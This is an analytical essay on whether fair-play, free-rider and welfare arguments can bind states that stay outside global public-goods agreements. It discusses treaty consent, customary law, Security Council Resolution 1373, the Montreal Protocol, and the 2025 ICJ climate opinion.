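# Fair-play and free-rider arguments for binding states that stay outside global public-goods agreements

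## The consent rule, public goods and the states that stay out

Some of the things states most want, such as a stable climate or freedom from man-made pandemics, depend on restraint by many governments. Governments usually arrange this by treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. A government can therefore refuse the limits and still enjoy the safety that results when others accept them. A state that declines to join an agreement, or leaves it, while others carry it out is a holdout. International lawyers and political philosophers have long disputed whether anything obliges a holdout to do its part anyway, and the question now has practical importance for people who want states to agree on limits to dangerous AI systems. Some lawyers would allow international bodies to make law for states that never accepted it. Some philosophers rely on the principle of fair play, which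 holds that those who benefit from others' rule-governed restraint owe them similar restraint. Critics of both positions appeal to sovereignty and the right of peoples to govern themselves.

A hypothetical case illustrates how much a holdout can gain. Ten states each run a laboratory that engineers dangerous viruses, and each laboratory has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of starting a pandemic that reaches everybody. The chance of a year without a pandemic is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent, so the yearly risk is about 18 per cent. If nine states close their laboratories and the tenth keeps its own, the risk falls to 2 per cent for everyone, including the tenth state. That state gets most of the available safety without giving up anything, and its laboratory poses all the remaining risk.

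### The consent rule and custom

The tenth state's lawyers would begin with article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), under which a treaty creates no legal obligations or rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without its consent. Under article 35, an obligation binds a third state only if the parties intend it to and the state expressly accepts it in writing. For rights, article 36 presumes the third state's assent unless there is some sign to the contrary. An outsider can therefore acquire rights under a treaty by staying silent, but not obligations. Article 36 does require a state exercising such a right to keep to the conditions attached to it, which slightly resembles a fair-play requirement. But the article concerns legal rights that the parties meant to grant, whereas a lower risk of pandemic is a benefit that spills over to outsiders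 without any such grant.

Even a state that negotiated a treaty and voted to adopt it is free not to ratify it, as the legal scholar Helfer (2007) points out in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*. A state that does join can usually decline later amendments. Governments guard this freedom. Helfer records that they objected loudly when the UN Secretariat suggested that certain treaties might enter into force automatically for every state that neither voted against them nor opted out. He calls the shortfall in membership that results from this freedom the participation deficit, and the shortfall in compliance among states that did join the compliance deficit.

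The main qualification to the consent rule is customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states generally do and accept as law. Article 38 of the United Nations convention allows a treaty rule to bind states that never agreed to the treaty if the rule has become customary. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) sets out the test. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old, and states must follow it from a sense of legal right or obligation. A rule's appearance in many treaties does not necessarily make it customary. A state's silence can count as acceptance if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

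A rule of customary international law binds almost every state. The exception is a state that objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting, which lawyers call a persistent objector. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the UN's International Law Commission, sets strict conditions for this exception. The state must object clearly and publicly, repeat the objection whenever silence would suggest that it had given up, and prove that it has done all this. An objection made after the rule has formed has no effect. The commission's example is the group of states that opposed the emerging rule allowing a territorial sea of twelve miles because they wanted narrower limits. If enough states object, there is no general practice and therefore no rule. The commission leaves open how this applies to peremptory norms, the small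 class of rules from which no state may depart.

Britain used both defences against the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In July 2017, ExchangeMonitor reported, 122 states voted for the text, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, while Britain, France, Russia and the United States had boycotted the talks. The UK government's *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, issued immediately afterwards, said that Britain would not join, so the treaty would not bind it. The statement also rejected any argument that the treaty could develop into custom binding on Britain or other non-parties. This objection could hardly have been clearer or earlier, but Britain may not need it, because a practice that includes no nuclear-armed state is hardly representative.

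Customary international law constrains non-parties most on climate change. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over greenhouse gases. The court held that states need not conclude treaties, but that custom obliges all of them to prevent significant harm to the environment and to make good-faith efforts towards collective action. These duties are the same for parties and non-parties. A non-party may, in certain instances, satisfy them by co-operating in a way equivalent to a party. If it does not co-operate in this way, it has the full burden of showing that its policies conform to them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) connected the opinion to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty.

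The opinion has two limits. It is not binding, as Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) notes, although it carries weight as an authoritative reading of law that does bind states. The duties are also loose, since they require diligence and good faith but leave each state some discretion over how it controls its emissions. The legal case would be even weaker for a newly discovered danger, because customary law cannot bind any state until states have developed a practice.

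### Three ways of supplying a public good

Economists call a good public when it is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can shut others out). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard example. Some writers use the term for goods with only one of these features. Non-excludability causes most of the trouble with holdouts, because the members of an agreement cannot withhold the benefit from a state that will not contribute. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, describes how critics of the consent rule have increasingly based their case on goods of this kind since about 2000.

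Public goods differ in how individual efforts combine to produce them, and the effect of a state's refusal depends heavily on this difference. Suppose n states make efforts x₁ to xₙ, and let G be the amount of the good that everyone then enjoys.

For some public goods, the total provided is the sum of each party's efforts: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Winter air in a valley town gets cleaner with each household that stops burning wood, and cuts in emissions help the climate in the same way. One small country's refusal makes almost no difference to the total. Free riding typically arises in such cases, where a free rider takes a benefit without sharing the burden that others bear to produce it.

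The level of a weakest-link good is set by the smallest effort, G = min(x₁, …, xₙ). If several farmers each maintain a stretch of the same dyke, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* describes the eradication of smallpox as perhaps the greatest global public good ever provided. Eradication had this structure because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. A state that holds out cannot free-ride, because it destroys the good for itself along with everyone else, but its power to do so gives it something close to a veto.

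With a single-best-effort good, only the largest contribution counts: G = max(x₁, …, xₙ). If one neighbour pays for a streetlight, the whole street can see. The usual international example is deflecting an asteroid. Resources states confidently that this would happen, since one country acting alone would find it worth the money. That may be a little too optimistic, because if several countries can afford the rocket, each has a reason to wait for another to buy it. Only one rocket is needed, though, so the most that the other countries could owe is a contribution to its cost.

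The virus laboratories do not fit neatly under any one of these. If the good is the complete absence of risk, it is a weakest-link good, and the tenth state has prevented it from existing. If the good is a reduction in risk, the nine closures have produced a great deal of it, in a roughly additive way, and the tenth state benefits from it. The same government can look like a free rider or a saboteur depending on which good its accuser has in mind, and many real dangers can be described in both ways.

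### Why states stay out

Free riding is one of several reasons a state might refuse. The tenth state's government is a free rider if it privately agrees that virus engineering is not worth the danger, and would be alarmed if the other nine reopened their laboratories, but likes the income from its own. It is a sincere dissenter if it believes the research prevents more pandemics than it starts and would prefer all ten laboratories to stay open. In that case it receives the same reduction in risk, but does not regard the closures as a benefit on balance.

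A useful test for telling free riders from dissenters is whether the state would be glad or sorry to see the agreement collapse. Free riders have reason to present themselves as dissenters, so conduct is better evidence than speeches. A government that protests whenever a member breaks the rules presumably values the rules. Britain gave a dissenter's reasons for rejecting the nuclear ban. Its government argued that the treaty would not bring disarmament closer, that it risked weakening the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Britain still needed its deterrent. One can doubt this reasoning, but the charge of free riding is weak, because the states possessing nuclear weapons had stayed out and the ban therefore produced hardly any new restraint that could benefit Britain.

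A third kind of holdout wants to join on better terms. The tenth state might close its laboratory if the others paid to re-employ its scientists, or gave it five more years. Its leverage is greatest when the agreement provides a weakest-link good, because the others get nothing unless it joins. The other states cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it is extortion or a fair complaint about a bad deal, and the holdout may also be free-riding while it negotiates.

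A state that joins a treaty and then cheats is in a different position from one that stays out. It signed, and article 26 of the United Nations convention requires parties to perform in good faith. Under article 60, the other parties can respond to a material breach by agreeing unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. If the breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may also suspend its own performance. These remedies can't be used against an outsider, which has breached nothing. The case against a cheat also doesn't need a theory of fair play, because the cheat has broken a promise.

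Finally, a state may harm others, whether or not it has signed anything. If a virus escapes from the tenth state's laboratory, the victims' grievance would be just as strong if no other state had ever closed a laboratory. The free-riding complaint exists only because the other nine gave theirs up. Both complaints can be made against the tenth state, and against a heavy emitter of greenhouse gases, which makes it easy to credit the fair-play argument with force that really comes from the harm. The duty of prevention that the International Court of Justice relied on in its climate opinion concerns harm.

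### Three meanings of "bound"

The claim that a holdout "is bound" by an agreement can mean that it has a legal obligation, that it has a moral duty, or that it is liable to pressure. A state is liable to pressure if other states would not wrong it by penalising it or withholding favours until it changes course. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another, although each can be true without the other two.

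An old treaty might require a state to keep a lamp burning on a coast that ships no longer use. The state is legally bound until it finds a lawful way out. But letting the lamp go out would harm nobody, so it is hard to see a moral duty to keep it lit, and a neighbour that cut off trade over it would be behaving badly.

A state can also have a moral duty without a legal one, and without others having the right to enforce it. If one country shelters another's refugees during a war, at great expense, and suffers an earthquake years later, the country it helped surely owes it something. But no treaty requires that help, and the stricken country could not rightly impose sanctions to get it.

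In the remaining case, a country's railway track is wider than its neighbours'. The country has broken no law and done no wrong, but its neighbours may still decline to run trains across the border until it changes its gauge, provided they never owed it the service.

Pressure can also create legal obligations by leading a state to consent. The European Union required Eastern European countries to ratify certain treaties before they could join, and Helfer counts those ratifications as consensual so long as each country followed its own procedures for approving treaties. However, under article 52 of the United Nations convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter.

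## The case for making international law without every state's consent

Article 34 protects a state from treaties it has not joined, but does much less to protect it from institutions it has joined, some of which can impose new obligations on members even if they object. Helfer calls this nonconsensual international lawmaking, which he defines as creating a legal obligation that binds a member of a treaty or international organisation even though that member has not ratified, acceded to or otherwise affirmatively accepted it. He argues that for certain problems such rules leave every state better off. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, argues more broadly that international law relies far too heavily on consent and that the world will struggle to solve its largest problems until that changes.

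### How members acquire obligations they never accepted

The most direct method is delegation, in which states give some body the power to legislate for them. European Union directives work this way, as do certain decisions of the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can adopt measures that bind every UN member in order to maintain international peace and security. A resolution needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it.

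States can also let a majority change a treaty for everyone. At the International Monetary Fund, according to Helfer, certain amendments bind all members, even those that dissent, once three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the voting power approve them. Any group with more than 15 per cent of the votes can therefore block an amendment, and the United States has long held that share by itself. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can adjust the phase-out timetables. They must seek consensus first, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can bind all parties, provided it includes most of the industrialised countries voting and most of the developing ones. Most treaties instead require each state to ratify what the majority has adopted, or exempt states that object in time.

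International courts and expert committees can also bind a state to a rule it has not accepted, without any vote. Governments often attach reservations (exceptions from particular provisions) when they ratify a human rights treaty. Several tribunals have found a reservation invalid and held the state to the whole treaty, including the provision it had refused to accept. In 2002 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that the ban on executing people for crimes they committed as minors had become a peremptory norm, which allowed it to disregard the United States' persistent objections to the ban.

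### The trade-off between joining and obeying

A rule that binds reluctant members reduces the participation deficit, at least formally. But international law has no police force, and a government that resents a rule can often ignore it. Helfer thinks its other options are usually worse. Renegotiating a treaty takes years and needs the other parties' agreement. Leaving means losing the other benefits of membership, and perhaps a good reputation too. Quiet disobedience has fewer drawbacks, especially where breaches are hard to detect. In an example Helfer borrows from the economist Scott Barrett, the countries of the former Soviet Union could not cut their ozone-depleting chemicals on schedule in the early 1990s. Withdrawal would have left them worse off and the other parties would not renegotiate, but the treaty specified no penalty for non-compliance.

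The prospect of such rules also makes governments warier of joining, so negotiators have to offer them more or ask less of them. Helfer sees signs of this in human rights treaties. Most let a state ratify without accepting the tribunal's jurisdiction over complaints, and most of the monitoring bodies can issue only recommendations.

Law made without every state's consent may therefore increase participation only by reducing compliance. According to Helfer, whether this happens depends largely on what a state would gain by breaking the rule while the others kept it.

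Terrorist financing is his most hopeful case. One country with lax banks can spoil the efforts of all the others, because the money will go there. Game theorists have modelled this as a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if all of them co-operate but can each catch a hare alone. With invented numbers, the payoffs to one state are:

| | Every other state freezes terrorist assets | At least one does not |
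|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | 2 | 0 |
| Do not freeze assets | 1 | 1 |

A state that expects all the others to freeze assets does best by freezing them too, so universal compliance would sustain itself once it began. But governments lack assurance that the others will comply, and a treaty that some states haven't joined can't provide it. A Security Council resolution covers every state at once. Helfer concludes that nonconsensual law can reduce both deficits together in problems of this kind.

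He describes compliance in such cases as a dominant strategy, which is too strong. A dominant strategy is best whatever the others do, and freezing assets is best here only if all the others do the same. For the resolution to work, each government must believe that the rest will obey. The UN had 192 members when he wrote. If each of the other 191 independently complies with probability p, freezing is the better choice only when 2 × p¹⁹¹ is greater than 1, so p must be above about 99.6 per cent. A UN vote seems unlikely to create that much confidence.

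In practice, partial co-operation against terrorism probably has some value. Helfer concedes that attacks continued after 2001 and considers two other models. Airport security may be a weakest-link good, where the least secure airport determines everyone's level of security. In a milder version, which he calls Weaker Link, extra effort elsewhere helps a little, but the least secure airport still creates most of the danger. Rich countries that terrorists target then have reason to pay for security in poor ones, and countries at low risk have reason to let them, so some free riding continues even though the rule binds everyone.

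Much environmental protection is harder still, because it has the structure of a Prisoners' Dilemma. Suppose that ten states can each cut pollution at a cost of 3, and that each cut gives all ten a benefit of 1. If all ten make the cut, each gets a benefit of 10 at a cost of 3, a net gain of 7. A state that cheats while the other nine comply gains 9, which is 2 more than it would gain by complying. Making the cuts compulsory doesn't change these figures, so the rule also needs a penalty worth more than 2, or a benefit worth more than 2 that only complying members receive (what economists call a club good).

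Helfer's argument is hard to use against free riders. Nonconsensual law works best in a Stag Hunt, where a state gains nothing by free riding and one that has not joined is likely to be worried that others won't cooperate, slow to act or short of money. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, states do gain by free riding, so a state bound by a treaty it would have stayed outside has the same reason to cheat once it is inside.

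### Resolution 1373

By September 2001 governments had negotiated twelve UN conventions against terrorism, but only two UN members had joined them all. The newest, on terrorist financing, had been ratified by only four states and was not yet in force. Less than three weeks after the attacks on the United States, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which required every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The Council took the core provisions directly from the financing convention, so governments that had declined to ratify it, or had not yet done so, were still bound by its main obligations.

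The Council had used its Chapter VII powers many times before, but Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that until 2001 it had used them only for particular conflicts. The new duties were general and abstract, like those in a statute. Talmon (2005) reports in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that Costa Rica's representative said the Council had legislated for the rest of the international community for the first time in history. The Council did something similar in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorist groups.

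The Council also created a Counter-Terrorism Committee, to which all members had to report. None of the earlier conventions had a monitoring body. The committee soon found that many governments lacked the means to comply and began arranging technical help for them, although the resolution had not given it that job. Helfer takes this as a sign that terrorism is a weakest-link or weaker-link problem. The reports also helped to distinguish governments that were unable to comply from those that were unwilling.

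By early 2005 states had reportedly frozen $147 million belonging to 435 people and groups with links to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, although Helfer warns that the figures may be inflated. By April 2007, 156 states had ratified the financing convention. But it is hard to know how much of this resulted from the resolution's legal force. The attacks had frightened governments, and the United States could reward or punish them through aid. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, was also blacklisting countries with weak financial controls, and markets reacted quickly to its lists. The ratifications are also an odd measure of nonconsensual law's success, because a state that ratifies a convention consents to it.

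### Ozone and human rights

When Helfer wrote, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made every adjustment by consensus and had never used their power to outvote a dissenter. This suggests to him that protecting the ozone layer was worth the cost to all of them. But the power may have influenced negotiations even though no one used it, because a state has less to gain by holding out if it knows that the others can outvote it.

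The power to bind members of an environmental treaty by majority vote covers only fine adjustments. States take on the main obligations by joining. If new science later shows that stricter limits would benefit everybody, majority voting mainly saves time. If some members would lose from stricter limits, majority voting can bind them, but they also have the most reason to cheat. The Montreal parties deal with this partly through club goods. They give developing members money and technology, and can suspend this help. When Mauritania failed to comply, they withdrew its developing-country status and important benefits.

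Human rights law gives this case the least support. A government can stop torturing prisoners without waiting for any other government to do so, and it usually gains little when a distant country stops. It therefore has no collective benefit to protect by accepting a ruling it dislikes. When the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the main treaties, claimed the power to decide whether states' reservations were valid, Britain, France and the United States formally objected. In the late 1990s three Caribbean countries denounced human rights treaties and withdrew from the jurisdiction of tribunals whose rulings had in effect abolished the death penalty in the region. Resistance isn't inevitable, since European governments regularly carry out the judgments of their own human rights court. But Helfer expects nonconsensual rulings to be well received only where governments already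 support the direction in which the law is moving.

### Guzman's case against consent

Guzman argues that the consent rule gives international law a strong bias towards the status quo because it blocks beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. If every affected state can refuse a change, only changes that leave each of them at least as well off as before can pass. Economists call these Pareto improvements. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement requires only that the winners gain more than the losers lose, whether or not the winners compensate the losers. If cleaning up a river would cost the upstream state 5 and save the downstream state 8, the cleanup is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, but the upstream state will refuse it.

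The downstream state could offer 6 for the clean-up, which would leave both states better off. Guzman accepts this in principle, but his next premise is that such deals are hard to arrange and become much harder as the number of parties grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original post-war trade agreement. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 153 members by 2012, and its negotiating round had gone on since 2001 without success. Some agreements fail altogether, while others survive because the negotiators make the text so vague or undemanding that everyone can sign. A state can also demand payment for accepting a rule that would burden it very little, because the others need its signature.

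Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, describes another way holdouts can weaken agreements. When an institution must approve a text by consensus before states can ratify it, a state can extract concessions on a rule it never intends to accept. He thinks this probably happened in 2010, when members of the International Criminal Court adopted amendments on the crime of aggression.

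But Meyer also gives a good reason to keep some vetoes. A poor country might accept stricter patent rules now in return for cuts in rich countries' farm subsidies, to be negotiated later. If it can block the later agreement, it has some assurance that the rich countries will make those cuts. Without that power, it might be foolish to concede first. Removing vetoes could therefore prevent some bargains while making others possible.

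Public goods pose an extra difficulty because states can profit by refusing to join, which Guzman illustrates with sea fishing. A state keeps all the fish that its boats catch but shares the harm from depleted stocks with everybody else. It therefore does best by staying outside a conservation treaty that the others obey. States could give an international organisation the power to set quotas, but each would have to agree to join, so the same problem would arise. In 1958 states at a UN conference agreed that overfishing endangered stocks, but on conservation near other states' coasts they could agree on little more than a duty to negotiate.

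Unilateral action broke the deadlock. Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights within twelve miles of its coast soon after the conference, and within fifty miles in 1972. It cut the lines of British boats, boarded ships and detained fishermen. The International Court of Justice ruled for Britain in 1974, but in 1975 Iceland extended its claim to 200 miles. Other coastal states were making similar claims, and Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could not stop them by withholding consent. In 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea accepted coastal states' control of economic activity within 200 miles, which gave each coastal state a reason to conserve the fish in its own waters.

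This story fits oddly in a case for nonconsensual law, because no majority outvoted a selfish minority. Iceland was, if anything, the state that refused to accept the prevailing rule. Guzman concludes that governments agree more readily once they can't keep the old arrangement. He finds the same pattern in the founding of the World Trade Organization, when developing countries had to accept strict intellectual property rules or lose their place in the trading system. He admits that the method can feel like a thief's offer of "your money or your life". It also has limited use. Coastal states could turn fish into something close to private property, but no state can do that with a share of the climate. The method didn't work for all fish either. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler 245 nautical miles off Newfoundland because the turbot stock extended beyond the limit.

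Another way to remove the status quo is to write a treaty that binds nobody unless every state joins. No state can then free-ride, but a single state that keeps refusing can prevent the agreement from taking effect. In 2012 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 189 members, with India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan outside. Guzman suspects that at least one of these four would have preferred no treaty, and an all-or-nothing clause would have let any such state block it.

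His remaining premise is that people overrate what consent achieves. States often break treaties they have signed, so consent does not guarantee that they obey. A rule can also be worth having even if it is often broken. Armies commit war crimes in almost every major war, but the ban on them is still worthwhile if it reduces their number. Requiring every state's consent may not make rules more legitimate either, since few people would call a national parliament more legitimate if every member had a veto.

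Guzman proposes surprisingly mild remedies. He considers a world legislature utopian and expects little more from the Security Council, because its permanent members can block anything that threatens their interests. He wants international organisations to issue more recommendations, standards and codes without unanimous approval, tribunals to develop the law at its edges, and governments to press reluctant states to follow. Most of this would be soft law, meaning norms with some legal character but no binding force. A holdout that ignored a recommendation would face more pressure than it does now but would not be breaking the law.

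### Consent to a procedure

Helfer's examples may not be nonconsensual, since UN members accepted the Charter, which gives the Council its powers. Helfer replies that most treaties don't openly commit their members to an ever-growing body of law, and that a new obligation can limit a state's sovereignty and so tempt it to disobey, even if it once endorsed the procedure that produced the obligation. He also cites the German international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who argued that a state that accepts majority voting has not accepted the substance of every later amendment, and who called such advance consent "a pure legal fiction".

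Helfer's reply explains why a government might disobey, and Tomuschat's shows that the government did not choose the rule, but neither shows that the obligation has no basis in consent. Someone who joins a tennis club and votes against higher fees still owes the fees, because joining meant accepting the club's decisions. The member might not have to pay if the committee went beyond its powers, for example by fining members for playing at another club.

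Much of the dispute over Resolution 1373 is about whether the Council exceeded its powers in this way. Hinojosa Martínez examined the Charter, its history and governments' reactions, and concluded that the Council has a legislative capacity. IILJ's *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2006), a panel report, notes that states can refuse to comply if the Council stretches its powers beyond credibility. Leaving the UN is less realistic, since Helfer thinks it highly implausible that any country would try and says that the legality of withdrawal is unsettled. Consent given on joining surely counts for less when a member cannot realistically leave, though it may still count for something.

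### States outside the institution

Helfer illustrates the participation deficit with the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty that he thought had little hope unless all the major emitters joined. Yet his definition covers only members, and he expressly excludes the effects of treaties on non-parties. Kyoto's parties could not have created a duty for a state that had never joined, whatever majority they used to amend the treaty. The same limit applies to the voting rules of the International Monetary Fund and the Montreal Protocol.

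The Security Council can also reach states that stay outside a particular treaty, because they are almost certainly members of the UN. Helfer mentions that the Council could in theory order UN members to ratify and obey environmental treaties. It would first have to find a threat to the peace, and any of its permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) could veto an order against itself. In the case of the ten virus laboratories, the Council might be able to close the tenth, unless that laboratory belonged to a permanent member.

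### From a useful rule to a duty

Both scholars argue mainly from welfare, and Helfer says he is not addressing whether nonconsensual rules are democratic or legitimate. A rule may benefit the world as a whole without giving a state that loses by it a reason to obey. Suppose a family could spare its neighbours a long detour by letting them drive across its garden. The neighbours' gain might easily exceed the damage to the lawn, but that would not give them a right of way. Most people would expect them at least to offer payment, which the Kaldor-Hicks test does not require. Guzman allows that, on one reading, the intellectual property agreement may have left developing countries worse off, with no benefit that made up for it.

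The welfare argument also gives no special weight to free riding. One country might get nothing from an agreement and lose heavily by joining, while another benefits every day from the members' restraint. If the rest of the world would gain enough from binding either country, the argument for binding each is equally strong. People who complain about free riders usually think it matters whether a country takes the benefits.

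## Whether consent has lost ground in practice

Helfer and Guzman argue about how international law should treat reluctant states. Many lawyers went further and predicted that governments facing shared dangers would hand more decisions to international bodies that vote by majority. Krisch tested this prediction and found that governments had kept formal lawmaking largely consensual, but increasingly bypassed it by acting alone or through informal groups in which powerful states have the most say.

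### Antitrust, climate change and terrorist financing

Krisch studied three areas of regulation, which correspond roughly to single-best-effort, aggregate and weakest-link goods. If the need for public goods is driving states away from consent, they should move further from it for some kinds of good than for others.

Antitrust law forbids companies from fixing prices or abusing a monopoly. If vitamin makers in several countries secretly agree on a price, buyers everywhere pay too much, and one strong regulator can break up the cartel to everybody's benefit. The United States has long been willing to act alone. In 1945 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa that American law could apply to agreements foreign companies made abroad, if the companies intended to affect American imports and succeeded. The European Union later adopted a similar approach, though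 its court has been somewhat more cautious.

Attempts to negotiate a worldwide antitrust treaty failed. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has argued that they failed because governments expected to gain too little. Krisch notes that this explanation leaves out how unilateral regulation affected those expectations. A government that can already punish foreign cartels has less reason to accept limits on its own policy in return for a treaty.

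Climate change is much harder for one government to deal with alone, and the main instruments have been treaties that any state could refuse to join. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions by an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but the United States never ratified it. The European Union tried to extend its rules to outsiders by including international flights in its emissions-trading scheme. From 2012, foreign airlines landing in Europe were supposed to hold permits for the whole journey. The United States, China and others objected strongly, and the EU soon suspended the rule for intercontinental flights.

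Governments overrode consent most in the fight against terrorist financing, using tools such as UN Security Council Resolution 1373 and the blacklists of the Financial Action Task Force. The task force has a few dozen members and no founding treaty, but it writes standards for the whole world and blacklists countries that never agreed to them.

Of these measures, only the resolution clearly created a new international obligation for states that had not accepted it. When an American court fines a foreign cartel, the companies have to pay, but their home country acquires no duty. The task force puts pressure on governments but does not legally bind them. Helfer and Guzman wanted rules that would hold reluctant states to a common effort, but much of what Krisch describes is strong states regulating as they see fit.

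He doesn't recommend it. In a footnote he expresses some sympathy with the argument for overriding consent, but calls it one-sided because it leaves out arguments about who ought to decide what. He expects most states to lose control as the number of decision-makers shrinks, and thinks their new rights to be heard make up for little of that loss.

Three areas are too few to establish a general trend. The antitrust example also seems to show a long-standing practice rather than a recent weakening of consent, since the Alcoa ruling dates from 1945, the year governments founded the United Nations. Krisch's evidence is stronger against the prediction he was testing, that majority voting would replace consent. If that were happening, majority voting should have made some progress on climate change, where wide participation was clearly needed, but it made very little.

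### What his critics disputed

Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, reply that consent was never much of an obstacle to a few powerful states. These states could exploit the division of international law into many separate treaties, and weaker states signed because the consequences of staying out were too severe. Benvenisti and Downs borrow the legal scholar Joseph Weiler's comparison of most states' consent to that of a computer user who clicks "I Agree" when upgrading an operating system.

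If they are right, some of the consent that has been lost was only apparent, and they see some advantage in losing it. A powerful government that openly imposes a rule has to give its critics reasons, while one that can point to a signed treaty may avoid doing so. They therefore think Krisch has not substantiated the claim that most states have less influence outside traditional treaty-making. But their reply rests largely on a suspicion, and hearing a government's reasons is worth much less to a state than being able to refuse the rule.

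Their objection concerns weak states, whose consent others can often obtain by making refusal too damaging. Others usually can't do this to a powerful state, so it really is free to refuse. The consent rule therefore protects strong states more effectively than weak ones, although it is formally the same for all.

Benvenisti and Downs also doubted that the trend would last. They attributed much of it to George W. Bush's government, which preferred voluntary partnerships and "coalitions of the willing" to binding treaties. They thought that a declining power would probably return to formal institutions to preserve its advantages while it could, and suggested that the American negotiations for a Pacific trade agreement might be an early sign of this. Their expectation has fared badly, since the United States abandoned the agreement in 2017 and the other eleven countries went ahead without it,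 suspending many of the intellectual property rules that American negotiators had wanted.

Ginsburg (2014), in *From Contract to Status*, accepts more of Krisch's account. The nineteenth-century scholar Henry Maine held that legal systems tend to move from status, where birth or rank settles a person's duties, to contract, where agreement does. Ginsburg sees international law moving partway back toward status. But he expects states to use the new methods for public goods only in the rare cases where powerful governments identify a problem and work to solve it. He is more pessimistic than Krisch about climate change because of carbon leakage. If China and the United States agreed to cut their emissions, some factories might move to countries with weaker rules. He concludes that the climate is partly a weakest-link good.

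Leakage is a serious problem, but it makes the climate a weakest-link good only if emissions outside an agreement rise by as much as its members cut theirs. If the members cut their emissions by R tonnes and a fraction λ of this reappears elsewhere, the world's emissions fall by (1 − λ)R. A cut of 100 million tonnes with 20 per cent leakage, for example, still lowers world emissions by 80 million tonnes. As long as λ is below 1, each member's cuts add to the total reduction, but a country outside the agreement gains both from the milder climate and from the factories that move there. Leakage therefore gives states a further reason to stay out, and it gives members a stronger complaint against those that do.

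A more basic objection is that the changes are at the edge of international law. Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, points out that people who report the erosion of consent mostly cite soft law and the unilateral decisions of powerful states. These examples are weak evidence of how states make binding international rules. Krisch could agree, since he finds that formal law kept much of its consensual character. The remaining disagreement is about how much formal law still matters when so much governing happens outside it. Consent's role in making formal law has not changed greatly. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, still calls state consent the primary mechanism for making and amending international rules, although she doubts that it deserves all the praise it gets.

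### What the climate opinion requires of outsiders

Krisch noted in 2014 that lawyers typically considered customary law too slow and unpredictable to be much use for regulation. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used it to set out the obligations of states outside the climate treaties. Those states had not been outvoted by a majority or pressured by a powerful state to accept the rule.

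The court regarded the duties to prevent environmental harm and to co-operate as linked. It had developed the duty of prevention partly in disputes between neighbours, such as Argentina's case against Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. Greenhouse gases are different because the damage comes from total emissions, and nobody can trace a particular flood to one country's power stations as they can trace a dirty river to a mill. The court held that states have the duty anyway, because many contributions together can create a risk of significant harm even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share of the responsibility. So a government can't excuse itself by arguing that its own emissions would make little difference.

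The duty requires due diligence, which means a state must use all the means at its disposal but need not guarantee a result. The court named several factors that make this standard more demanding, including better scientific evidence, more probable or more serious harm, and greater wealth and technical capacity. Wealth and capacity matter for powerful holdouts because the law requires more of a rich country than of a poor one.

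Treaties affect outsiders through this standard, because the parties' conduct helps define a vague duty that outsiders already have. To decide what diligence requires, the court looks at current international standards, which can include decisions that the treaty parties take at their conferences. It also held that the parties' practice in carrying out the climate treaties informs the customary duties. This does not mean that the whole Paris Agreement has become custom. For example, the agreement requires each party to submit a national plan every five years, and nothing in the opinion clearly imposes that timetable on a country that never joined.

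The court found support for the duty to co-operate in the UN Charter, a 1970 General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states, and many environmental instruments. It also gave the practical reason that states acting without co-ordination might achieve nothing meaningful. The co-operation must be sustained, and a government may not present its contribution as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. The common policy that states develop must share the burdens equitably. The law professor Caroline Foster, in *The “Duty To Cooperate”*, welcomes this part of the opinion as a major contribution and describes growing momentum towards recognising such obligations.

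Suppose two countries leave the Paris Agreement. The first keeps publishing targets, tightening them, carrying them out and helping poorer countries pay for their own cuts. The second stops doing all this and announces that cheaper technology will bring its emissions down. The first country is more likely to benefit from the court's allowance for equivalent co-operation, but the court does not specify when such co-operation is enough or how to measure equivalence.

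The second country is not automatically in breach, and it may be right about the technology. But it would carry the burden of proof, which could matter a great deal in a lawsuit, because the complaining state would ordinarily have to prove the breach. A country that stays in the treaties and obeys them is in a better position, since the court treats full compliance in good faith as a sign of substantial compliance with custom. The two sets of obligations remain separate, though, so meeting the treaty obligations does not automatically satisfy the customary ones.

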